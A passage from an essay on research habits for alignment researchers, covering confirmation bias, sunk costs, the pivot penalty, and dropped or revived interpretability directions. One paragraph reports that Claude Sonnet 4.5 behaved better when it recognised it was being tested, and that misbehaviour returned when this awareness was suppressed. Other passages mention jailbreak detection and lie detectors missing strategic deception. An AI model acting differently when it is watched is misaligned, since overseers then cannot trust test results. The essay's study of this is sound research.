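Platt supported strong inference mainly with examples from fast-moving fields, especially molecular biology. He did not compare scientists who used it with similar scientists who didn't. The laboratories Dunbar studied were also in molecular biology, yet their scientists usually began by blaming the method. There is some experimental support for considering two possibilities at once. In 1980 Ryan Tweney and colleagues changed Wason's task by telling participants to find two rules, DAX and MED. DAX was Wason's rule and MED covered every other sequence. About 60% of participants got the rule right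 on their first announcement, roughly three times the usual share. Testing a guess about MED made them try sequences that did not fit their guess about DAX. In the same series of experiments, telling participants to look for disproof changed the sequences they proposed but did not make them more successful.

### Predictions written down beforehand

Written predictions help partly because scientists forget how they reached their conclusions. *"On-Line" Inductive Reasoning In Scientific Laboratories* (Dunbar, 1997) reports that scientists had forgotten key parts of their reasoning as little as two days after a meeting, and were very surprised by the transcripts. In four interviews over nine months, the researcher who studied the immune cells never recalled that the group had worked out the explanation together.

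Writing down the standard for a good test also makes it harder to change the standard later. After a widely publicized clinical trial found that vitamin C did not help cancer patients, the chemist Linus Pauling, who believed it did, published a mathematical model of what a sound cancer trial requires. According to Mercier and Heintz, that trial was the only study that fell short. The model would have been much more convincing if Pauling had published it before the trial.

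The best evidence comes from registered reports, which a journal reviews and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Part of this gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, and part because ordinary journals reject negative results. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that predictions succeed much less often than the ordinary literature implies.

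Strict rules can also exclude good judgement. When the physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron, he reported only 58 of 140 observations of oil drops, and his belief that charge has a smallest unit guided the selection. His rival Felix Ehrenhaft used many observations that Millikan would have discarded, and wrongly concluded that charges smaller than the electron's exist. A researcher should be free to depart from a plan, as long as readers can see the departure and the excluded data.

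For a quick experiment, a sentence or two is enough to record the expected result, how confident the researcher is, and what result would make them drop the idea. Over a few dozen experiments, these notes also show how often the researcher's predictions fail, which someone relying on memory is likely to underestimate.

### Criticism by other people

The brainstorming experiments found that groups are worse than individuals at producing ideas, but groups may be better at correcting them. At one meeting that Dunbar analysed, a researcher drew 11 conclusions about how HIV works, and colleagues narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them. Mercier and Heintz explain this by arguing that reasoning evolved to persuade other people and evaluate what they say. On this view, people mostly look for arguments that support their own side, but they are good at telling strong arguments from weak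 ones when someone else makes them.

The critics need to know different things. *How real science labs work* reports that in laboratories where everyone had a similar background, scientists tended to respond to problems by adjusting temperatures and concentrations until something worked. Groups with more varied backgrounds could compare the problem with similar ones they had seen elsewhere.

The evidence that criticism helps is detailed but lacks a comparison group. The successful laboratories Dunbar studied all held weekly meetings, so he could not measure how they would have done without the meetings. Mahoney's experiment shows that outside critics can have the same bias as an author. Criticism is most useful from people who would be pleased to find the idea wrong, or at least have no reason to want it to be right.

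### A convincing explanation of a neuron

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, are especially exposed to Wason's problem because they often begin by looking at cases that suggest an explanation. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe individual neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and briefly described what they had in common. If every passage mentions a year, for example, "this neuron responds to years" sounds convincing. OpenAI scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity.

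Later that year, Jing Huang and colleagues published a stricter test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. If a neuron represents years, it should be active on all mentions of years and on nothing else, and changing its activity should change how the model handles years. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or none of the expected effect. Looking only at the passages that activate a neuron most would have missed these errors, because those passages leave out the years that don't activate it and the unrelated text that activates it more weakly.

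In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues added a control by applying sparse autoencoders to networks with random weights as well as to trained language models. Sparse autoencoders are a newer tool that separates a network's activity into features meant to be easier to describe than neurons. In many settings, automatically written descriptions of the random networks' features scored about as well as descriptions of the trained models' features. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a description has captured something the model learned, unless researchers also show that the same procedure produces much lower scores for a random network.

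## Sunk costs and the cost of changing direction

A researcher can accept that a result counts against an idea and still keep working on it, because stopping would seem to waste the time already spent. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) called this the sunk-cost effect, a greater tendency to continue something after investing money, effort or time in it. Unlike confirmation bias, which affects what people believe about an idea, the sunk-cost effect can keep them working on one they no longer believe in. Sunk costs can't be recovered, so only future costs and benefits should influence the decision to continue.

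### Experiments on sunk costs

In Arkes and Blumer's best-known experiment, students imagined running an airline company developing a plane that radar couldn't detect. The company had invested $10 million and the project was 90% complete when a rival began selling a faster and more economical version. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the remaining 10% of the money to finish. Other students read that the company had not started, and that an employee had suggested spending $1 million on such a plane. Only 10 of these 60 students agreed to spend the money.

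Another group considered starting a new $10 million plane, and again 10 of 60 agreed. Arkes and Blumer concluded that the money already spent caused the difference in answers. But the groups in each comparison also faced different choices about future spending. In the first story, another $1 million buys a $10 million plane. In the other two, $1 million buys a $1 million plane and $10 million buys a $10 million plane. Some students may have wanted to finish because a nearly complete plane looked like a bargain.

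A second problem has a similar weakness. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, could not return either, and expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. But when other students imagined winning a free trip and choosing between the same two, 44 of 86 also picked the one worth $100. Many people given the original problem may have taken the higher price as a sign of quality.

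In the cleanest of the questionnaires, students imagine they have bought two identical frozen dinners, one for $3 and the other for $5. A friend cancels, so they can eat only one and must throw the other away. The choice doesn't change what they eat or how much they have spent, yet 21 of 89 students would eat the $5 dinner and only two the $3 one. Arkes and Blumer think people also continue with failing projects because stopping would look wasteful.

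They also ran a field experiment with 54 people who bought season tickets to a university theatre. Some paid the full $15, and others received a discount of $2 or $7 at random. Those who paid in full used 4.1 tickets on average during the first five plays, compared with 3.3 in each discount group. The difference disappeared in the second half of the season. The experiment measured real behaviour, but the groups were small and the $7 discount had no more effect than the $2 one.

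Students who read about the nearly finished plane gave it a 41% chance of financial success, and those who read about the proposed one gave it 34%. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether high estimates led people to continue or people raised their estimates to justify continuing. Training in economics didn't seem to help. When Arkes and Blumer repeated the ski-trip question with 181 students, about a third chose the $100 trip, whether or not they had studied economics.

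Later work generally supports the effect but suggests it is smaller and less consistent than the early experiments implied. A 2014 meta-analysis by Roth and colleagues combined 98 effect sizes and found the effect robust. Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, repeated three of Arkes's later experiments on avoiding waste with 659 people. Two of the three results replicated, with effects around 60% and 40% of the original size.

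There is weaker evidence that people persist longer with decisions they made themselves. In 1976 Barry Staw found that business students put more money into a failing option when they felt responsible for choosing it. FORRT lists two attempts to replicate his paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. One failed and the other had mixed results.

Researchers mostly invest time, and a 2001 study by Dilip Soman suggested that people care less about sunk time than about sunk money. Petrov and colleagues repeated three of Soman's experiments in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*. Chambers (2023) describes the results as mixed in *Mixed evidence for the hypothesis that sunk cost effects are weaker*, so researchers have no good reason to think that investing time instead of money protects them from the sunk cost effect.

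Past losses can also make people stop too early. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* (2025), 90% of people who imagined losing $10 on the way to a show would still buy a $10 ticket. Only 77% would buy a second ticket if they had lost the first, although the loss was worth the same. A researcher who has just lost three months to a broken dataset might abandon a good project for the same reason.

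### Scientists and failing projects

Students answering questions about planes and ski trips are in a very different position from scientists who know their projects well. *Scientists' commitment to underperforming research projects* (2015) reports a study in which 96 scientists each judged 32 scenarios about whether to keep investing in a project that was doing badly. Scientists with more past success were more willing to continue. The link was stronger among those with larger professional networks, closer ties and mostly positive feedback from their contacts.

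The study's hypothesis was that frequent communication would strengthen the link too, but the link was stronger among scientists who communicated with their networks less often. Scientists who talk to colleagues only occasionally may hear encouragement without the details of what is going wrong, though the study wasn't designed to test this explanation.

Some of this persistence could be sensible, since people who have rescued weak projects before may be better at rescuing another. The scenarios measured what scientists said they would do, so they could not show whether continuing would have succeeded. Still, positive feedback from friends is weak evidence of a project's prospects. A well-connected researcher with a good record has good reason to ask someone outside that circle before committing another six months.

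Perignat and Fleming (2022), in *Sunk‐Cost Bias and Knowing When to Terminate a Research Project*, interviewed chemists in universities and industry about how they end projects. They argue that the optimism chemists need to get through repeated setbacks also encourages them to continue when success has become very unlikely. They recommend setting controls that make the decision depend on data, and provide a decision matrix summarizing the practices they found. Interviews can show how chemists approach the problem, but not how many failing projects they continue or whether the controls save time overall.

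The same optimism is probably common in alignment, where most ideas fail and a researcher may need several attempts to test even one properly. Telling researchers to be less optimistic could therefore do harm. It seems better to let them be optimistic while they work and to set dates for them to compare the project with alternatives.

### Comparing a project with its best alternative

To make that comparison, a researcher can estimate the expected value of each project per remaining month:

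value per month = p × V / t

where p is the chance of a useful result from now on, V is the value of that result, and t is the number of months still needed. The units of V don't matter as long as they are the same for both projects.

Suppose a project needs three more months and has a 10% chance of a result worth 100. Its expected value is 0.10 × 100 / 3, or about 3.3 per month. A new project that needs six months and has a 30% chance of an equally valuable result has an expected value of 5 per month, so the researcher should switch. If the months already spent have raised the first project's chance to 20%, its expected value is about 6.7 per month and the researcher should stay. The calculation doesn't include the number of months already spent, because past effort matters only through what it produced, such as working code, a dataset or a better chance of success.

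The calculation should also include the time it takes to switch. If the new project needs two months of preparation, its yield falls to 30 / 8, or 3.75, which is still above 3.3. With three months of preparation, the two projects have equal yields. Deadlines matter too, because someone whose fellowship ends in four months can't finish the six-month project. The rule would give them the wrong answer unless another person could take the project over.

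Errors in p can easily reverse the answer. In Arkes and Blumer's plane experiment, participants in the sunk-cost condition gave estimates seven percentage points higher. The same error would turn a 10% chance into 17% and raise the old project's yield from 3.3 to 5.7, enough to keep the researcher on the worse project. But people can also be too optimistic about new projects because they haven't met the problems yet. If the new project's true chance is 15%, it yields only 2.5, less than the old project's 3.3, and the researcher should have stayed. Having the same outsider estimate both chances would reduce the risk of bias from attachment to the old project and the novelty of the new one.

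Researchers can also test a project briefly before deciding whether to finish it. Suppose the first project could begin with a one-month test that has an 80% chance of showing that it will fail. In the other 20% of cases, the researcher would spend two more months and have an even chance of success. The overall chance is still 10%, but the expected time is 1 + 0.2 × 2, or 1.4 months, so the yield is 7.1 percentage points a month. The researcher should run the test before switching. Steinhardt gets the same advantage by starting with the parts most likely to fail. A project with a quick, decisive test ahead is therefore worth more than its low chance of success suggests.

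### When persistence is reasonable

Gwern Branwen argues in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* that many supposed sunk-cost errors are reasonable persistence. The fallacy is clear in a simple model where one option returns $10, another returns $6, and someone picks the second only because they picked it before. But real decisions involve risk, delayed rewards and the cost of switching, so someone who seems to be refusing to abandon a poor option may be investing in a later return.

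Branwen accepts that sunk costs are probably a problem in large organizations but doubts that psychology is the main cause. The usual example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding after it was clearly going to lose money. The British government privately regarded the plane as a commercial disaster, but political and legal obstacles prevented either country from pulling out. Continuing could benefit the officials and politicians responsible even if it was a waste for the country. A research group can have a similar problem if one of its members would lose a job or a thesis when a project stopped.

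For individuals, Branwen's main argument is about learning. Someone who is always too optimistic about new projects, and always moves to whichever looks best, may never finish anything or discover how their choices turn out. A tendency to finish projects could correct for this, even if it sometimes wastes effort. Branwen cites several experiments in which the sunk-cost effect shrank or disappeared once people could learn from repeated decisions.

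Past investment can also be evidence about the future. Branwen quotes a 2007 paper by McAfee and colleagues, who argue that past investment is irrelevant only in the special case where the chance of success in the next period never changes. If a project has ten known steps that take a month each, only one step remains after nine months, and continuing makes more sense than it did at the start. Animals seem to respond to prospects of this kind. In an experiment Branwen describes, how strongly mother mice defended their litters depended on how many pups they had at the time, and having raised more the week before made no difference.

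Past failure can also be a reason to stop. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a method can work, and that if it can, each month of work has a 20% chance of success. At the start, the chance of success in the next month is 10%. After six months without success, the researcher should be only 21% confident that the method can work, and the chance of success in the next month is about 4%. After a year without success, it is 1.3%. The researcher may feel closer to success each month, even though each failure makes it less likely that the method can work.

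Branwen's argument is therefore strongest for work with a known route to completion, such as building a dataset or making a prototype reliable. It is weaker when researchers are looking for a method that may not exist, as in much of alignment research. The claim that sunk costs do individuals little harm is also hard to assess, because people rarely learn what they would have achieved if they had stopped earlier.

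Strict rules against sunk-cost reasoning have drawbacks. In one study that Branwen cites, a bank tried to stop its loan officers from supporting bad loans. Some of them found ways around the new system, though it still seems to have been an improvement overall. A simpler method, which Branwen quotes from an online discussion, is to imagine having just been teleported into the present situation. A researcher could ask whether they would take over the project today if a colleague had left behind the same code, data and results.

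### The pivot penalty

The stopping rule treats the chance of success on a new project as something the researcher can estimate. For projects far from the researcher's earlier work, there is evidence that it tends to be low. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, examined 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015. They measured how far each paper moved from its authors' previous work, which they called a pivot, by comparing the journals it cites with the journals cited in the author's papers from the previous three years. The formula is

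pivot = 1 − (R₁ · R₂) / (|R₁| |R₂|)

where R₁ and R₂ list how often the new paper and the earlier papers cite each journal. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is 1 if they cite journals in the same proportions and 0 if they have no journals in common. For example, suppose 80% of an author's earlier citations went to journal A and 20% to journal B. A new paper that splits its citations 60–40 has a pivot of 0.06, one that splits them 20–80 has a pivot of 0.53, and one that cites neither journal has a pivot of 1.

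Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was in the most-cited 5% of its field and year. Papers with the smallest pivots were hits 7.4% of the time, and those with the largest only 2.2%. The hit rate fell steadily in between. This decline appeared in 93% of fields and became steeper over the decades. Patents showed a similar pattern, with hit rates of 8.0% for the smallest pivots and 3.8% for the largest.

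Some of this gap exists because the people who make large pivots differ from those who don't. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, the smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than that person's other work, and the largest were 1.8 points less likely. For a researcher with an average hit rate of 5%, the rates would be about 7.1% for the smallest pivots and 3.2% for the largest. That gap of 3.9 points is about three-quarters of the original 5.2.

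Large pivots were even rarer among the top 1% and the top 0.1% of papers than among the top 5%, so researchers who make them don't appear to gain a better chance of exceptional success in return for a lower average. Reputation seems to explain only part of the penalty, which was about 28% less steep among papers by the same person in the same journal. Papers with large pivots combined earlier work in unusual ways but made less use of the combinations standard in a field. This fits the view that newcomers often have original ideas without knowing enough about the constraints those ideas must satisfy.

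Hill and colleagues examined what happens when researchers have a strong reason to change direction by studying 146,744 who had cited a paper that a journal later retracted. After the retraction, their pivots grew by 2.5 percentage points compared with those of similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. Their hit rate fell by 0.4 points. Among the 16,413 who had cited the retracted paper more than once, pivots grew by 3.7 points and the hit rate fell by 0.7. A smaller study of researchers who had relied on psychology findings that failed to replicate gave similar results.

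These events make it less likely that larger pivots are linked to lower hit rates only because weaker researchers choose to pivot more. But the hit rates fell further than the pivots alone would explain. If the hit rate drops by about 5 points between the smallest and largest pivots, an increase of 2.5 percentage points in pivot size should lower it by only about 0.13 points, a third of the actual fall. A retraction probably also harms researchers in other ways, for example by making the work they built on the retracted paper less useful.

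*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) reports on an evaluation of Hill and colleagues' study commissioned by The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research. The evaluator praised the data and the wide coverage but thought the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The evaluator also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain some of the penalty, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure pivots. Hill and colleagues had addressed part of this criticism by repeating the analysis with broader fields and with different periods for counting citations, which gave similar results. The benefits are harder to measure because a pivot may help the field a researcher enters without earning that researcher many citations. Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring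 new fields* summarizes a *Nature* editorial arguing that science should encourage and reward such moves.

Other studies of changing subjects have had conflicting results. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, found that scientists who switched topics more often had fewer citations per paper at every career stage. Yu (2021), in *Become a better you*, followed more than 14,000 physicists and found that those who changed direction more tended to increase their impact more.

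These results may be compatible because the studies measured different behaviour. Someone can switch back and forth between two topics for decades or move once and stay, and Yu's measure of change was unrelated to how often people switched. Physicists may also have changed direction after an unusually poor period and then improved partly because their luck returned to normal. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) attributes the contradictions to differences in how studies measure switching and to factors such as career stage, which affect both switching and success.

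### Leaving an idea and leaving an area

This evidence supports dropping ideas within an area more than leaving the area. A researcher who gives up one kind of probe and tries another keeps the code, the colleagues and the knowledge of what has already failed. In the earlier example, the new project had a 30% chance of success in six months and yielded 5 a month. If the researcher first needed six months to learn an unfamiliar subject and then had half the chance of success, the project would yield 15 / 12, or 1.25 a month. A poor project in a familiar area could then be better than a promising one elsewhere, although finding a new idea in the familiar area would usually be better still.

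Hill and colleagues didn't measure how often people drop ideas. A paper with a small pivot could come from someone who has tried many ideas in one area or someone who has defended a single idea for years. Their results suggest that a nearby move has a smaller penalty than a distant one, but they can't show how many nearby moves a researcher should make.

Staying close to earlier work can also become a disadvantage when the field changes. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences before 2013, when deep learning began to displace older statistical methods. They measured each researcher's persistence on a 100-point scale, using a language model to compare the text of new papers with earlier ones. After 2012, papers by researchers who scored 10 points higher ranked about 1.8 percentile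 points lower in citations, although these researchers published about 0.28 more papers a year.

This penalty was close to zero until 2015 and grew afterward, so researchers had some time to adapt. About four-fifths of it remained when Bao and colleagues compared papers on the same topic, so working on unfashionable topics doesn't fully explain it. But the penalty was small, and in a separate comparison of 926 matched pairs the difference in citations was not statistically significant. Researchers who had been more productive were also slower to change, which agrees with the scenario study of past success.

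The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Under Bao and colleagues' measure, a researcher who applied deep learning to an old problem had moved away from their earlier work, even though they kept much of what they knew about it. Alignment researchers may often be able to change methods in the same way. Someone who has spent three years detecting deception with one interpretability method could drop the method and keep the test cases. Leaving the problem as well makes sense only if it has become much less important or someone else has solved it.

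People who move into alignment from another subject are choosing between areas that may differ greatly in importance. By the within-person figures, a researcher is about 2.2 times as likely to produce a hit with the smallest pivots as with the largest. A large move would still be worthwhile if a hit in alignment mattered more than 2.2 times as much as one in the researcher's old field. Many who move believe that it matters far more, but citation data can't show whether they are right.

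Interest in an urgent problem doesn't remove the penalty, though. When scientists from every field turned to COVID-19 in 2020, their papers appeared in better journals than usual, but those who had moved furthest from their earlier work lost most of that advantage. The 45% of COVID papers with the largest pivots were in less influential journals, on average, than non-COVID papers with small or medium pivots. People rushing into alignment because it seems urgent could face the same penalty.

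The penalty also depends on the field a newcomer comes from. A machine-learning engineer who begins to study deception in language models already cites many of the same conferences and can use the same tools, so the pivot may be small. A biologist who makes the same move has much more to learn. Hill and colleagues compared each paper with only its author's previous three years of work, so a newcomer who stays in alignment will soon stop counting as pivoting. They did not establish whether such a person's hit rate recovers, and they list this as a question for future work.

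The evidence on people at the start of their careers is more encouraging. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, analysed 171,347 PhD applications to a large US university, 38.5% of them from people applying outside the subject of their last degree. After they accounted for grades and other differences, the average change of subject was associated with a 5.3% lower chance of admission. Students who had changed subject also graduated more slowly, at a rate 10.7% lower at any given time. But they published about as much as other students and were cited about as often.

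These students had passed a selection process and received years of training in their new subject, and many people who move into alignment get neither. Distance from the new field seemed to reduce applicants' chance of admission only about a quarter as much when someone in that field had recommended them, although on the main measure of distance this difference could have been due to chance. In Hill and colleagues' data, larger teams and new co-authors were associated with more hits, but large pivots still did worse than small ones. Someone entering alignment from a distant field can therefore benefit from working with people who already know alignment, but should still expect their first few projects to go worse than work in their old field would have.

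## Alignment research directions that were dropped or taken up again

Citation records show how work fares after researchers change direction, but not why they changed. A few alignment groups have publicly explained such decisions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave up its main research push in 2020, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave a popular tool lower priority in 2025. In 2026, several groups returned to studying individual neurons, which much of the field had abandoned. A useful account of each decision covers what people had believed, what they had spent, what changed their minds, how long that took and what they kept.

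### Sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes a piece of text, each layer produces a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite this list as a sum of features:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where x is the list, each d is a fixed pattern that the SAE learns, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. An SAE may have more than 100,000 features. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction of x and penalizes the number of active features, so only a small fraction are active at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would match one concept that people could recognize.

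In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) reported promising results from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a small model and thought the main remaining obstacle to understanding large ones was engineering rather than science. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind took up SAEs as a possible way to get a readable account of any activity inside a model, and spent most of 2024 on them. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. The team kept reducing the reconstruction error for a given number of active features, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

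Later work confirmed that this measure can mislead. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team reported a more practical test. They used SAEs to detect harmful requests, including ones with jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt that trick a model into complying. They expected a classifier based on a few SAE features to learn the main concept, whereas an ordinary linear probe, which uses every number in x, seemed more likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples. If so, the SAE classifier would do better on unfamiliar prompts.

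The team trained both the linear probe and the SAE-based classifiers on 4,046 prompts given to Gemma 2, a Google model, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with different jailbreaks. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The linear probe scored about 0.999, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. A classifier with a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

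The reason was unclear. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts a model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail this test. Or the SAEs may have missed the right concepts, and better training could fix that. Smith and colleagues didn't think this result alone justified a change of direction. They were persuaded because SAEs had also done poorly in several other projects, at probing, at steering models and at removing knowledge from them. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which SAEs beat simpler methods.

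These projects were not all independent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on a wide range of datasets, and two of its five authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also worked on the harmful-request test. It seems unlikely that the researchers were biased against SAEs, though. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an account of the same project, says they "really wanted SAEs to win". Early results looked promising several times, but each time the advantage disappeared once the researchers compared SAEs with a strong enough simple method.

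Smith and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lower priority about a year and a half after *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared, but kept them as a tool. They had learned from an SAE feature that responded to question marks that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a classifier could have learned to detect questions instead of harm. They corrected this before the final comparison, and the correction probably helped the linear probe. They said they might return to SAE research if there were a particularly important and tractable question or significant progress on the main flaws of SAEs.

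Researchers who kept working on SAEs have a good reply. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues argued that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. A researcher looking for harmful intent can collect examples and train a probe, but one who doesn't know what is wrong with a model has no examples to collect and can instead look through its SAE features for something unexpected. Nanda's team had come to a similar view, so the remaining disagreement seems to be mostly about how much work this use justifies.

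Peng and colleagues' distinction fits the results well, but they drew it after many of the results were known. SAEs also need to be compared with simple methods when they are used for discovery, because Kantamneni and colleagues found that such methods could reveal accidental patterns in a dataset about as well as SAEs did.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In late 2025 Nanda's team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains its new approach. The team picks a goal that matters for safety, which it calls a "North Star", and measures progress toward it with a proxy task, an objective test on current models. It tries simple methods before complicated ones.

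The rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Researchers compared its internal activity on prompts about being in a test with its activity on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activity, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than this subtraction, although researchers had developed them partly to find cleaner patterns of this kind.

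The team tries to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if it shows no promise. Someone who wants to continue without a proxy task should set a new time limit and extend only once. Suppose one direction in ten is good, a good one has a 40% chance of showing promise in any two-week period, and a bad one never does. Dropping every direction that shows no promise in its first two weeks loses 60% of the good ones, while allowing one extension loses only 36%. But over 26 two-week periods, ignoring follow-up work, never extending would find about 1.04 good directions and allowing one extension about 0.85, because extensions use up time that could go to new directions.

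That advantage depends on having plenty of equally promising directions to try, and it disappears if the best ones take months to show results, because researchers following either rule would never find them. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and wants some of the field to do it. But it thinks researchers more often persist too long than give up too early, and it allows longer limits where experiments are slow.

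One commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that much of the field no longer aims to solve alignment. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that judging interpretability by whether it beats simpler methods favors work that improves a score, even if it doesn't help anyone understand the model better. Nanda's team recognizes part of this danger. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a test but miss strategic deception. The approach is therefore better for finding out whether a method is useful now than for deciding whether an ambitious theory deserves more time.

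### MIRI's research push

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that published its first alignment agenda in 2014, gave up its main research push without reporting a test like the one for SAEs. It had begun this work in 2017, hoping to find new foundations for AI that people could align, instead of relying on the usual way of training neural networks, which adjusts them step by step to reduce their errors. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) described the plan and announced that the organization would keep its research private by default.

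MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) called 2018 a great year and predicted six to eight hires by the end of 2019. In December 2019, MIRI still saw "steady progress" but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

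Soares didn't know whether the problem was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI had therefore dropped the direction without refuting it, and he still had some hope for the theory. MIRI stopped partly because the work was going too slowly to matter before powerful AI arrived. It also considered, as the stopping rule for single projects requires, that time spent rescuing the old work could go into finding a better plan. But it was pessimistic about most existing proposals, so it stopped without the healthier rival that Lakatos's rule requires.

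The push had lasted almost four years. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, though this covered the whole organization, including the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. Some researchers left, some tried to rescue the project and others looked for new directions. MIRI kept other theoretical work it had pursued alongside the push, such as infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses under consideration.

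A change in working conditions may have contributed to MIRI's decision to leave the 2017 work. During the pandemic, many of its researchers lived and worked together in small groups in rural areas. MIRI reported that this led to faster feedback and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was this decision. That is only MIRI's impression, since no similar group stayed in the office for comparison.

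In 2023 MIRI made a larger change. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy as its new top priority, although some technical research continued. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained the change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI now thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment in time. It also thought that ChatGPT's release and other developments had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss extinction risk, so governments might agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans.

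This decision depended on a forecast for the whole field and on a judgement that political action had become more promising. The failure of the 2017 work was not enough to justify it, because that failure is little evidence about whether other people's approaches can succeed. Some commenters on the announcement praised MIRI's humility. One predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from technical research. Another wondered whether staff hired for technical skills could adapt.

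Outsiders can't easily judge whether MIRI stopped its research at the right time, because most of the work is private. Each algorithm Christiano rejected came with an objection that others could check and use against later proposals. MIRI's published reasons for losing hope are much less useful to someone who wants to try a similar approach without repeating the same mistakes.

### The return to neurons

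Researchers sometimes return to directions that they or others had dropped. Much of the interest in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came from the belief that individual neurons, the units inside a neural network, were too confusing to study. By late 2026 several groups had challenged that belief.

Early interpretability researchers studied neurons directly, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network that represents more concepts than it has neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, so a single neuron takes part in several unrelated patterns.

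Anthropic tried to keep neurons as the unit of study by changing a model's design. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that the change raised the share of neurons a person could quickly interpret from 35% to 60%, but may have made other features harder to find. By 2023 Anthropic had concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. In its study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. OpenAI's 2023 project to describe neurons with GPT-4 found only about 1.7% of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

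Some researchers continued to work on neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons describe a language model's calculations as sparsely as SAE features do (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). This removed one of the main reasons for preferring SAEs.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, makes a much broader claim, arguing that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce that evidence and had started the OpenAI project. The example that introduced superposition was a car feature in InceptionV1 that appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks nothing later in the network used those neurons together to recover the car, and knows of no other published example.

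Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features but the same size and training data. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original network were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Neurons that seem to have several jobs often started with one and gained related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

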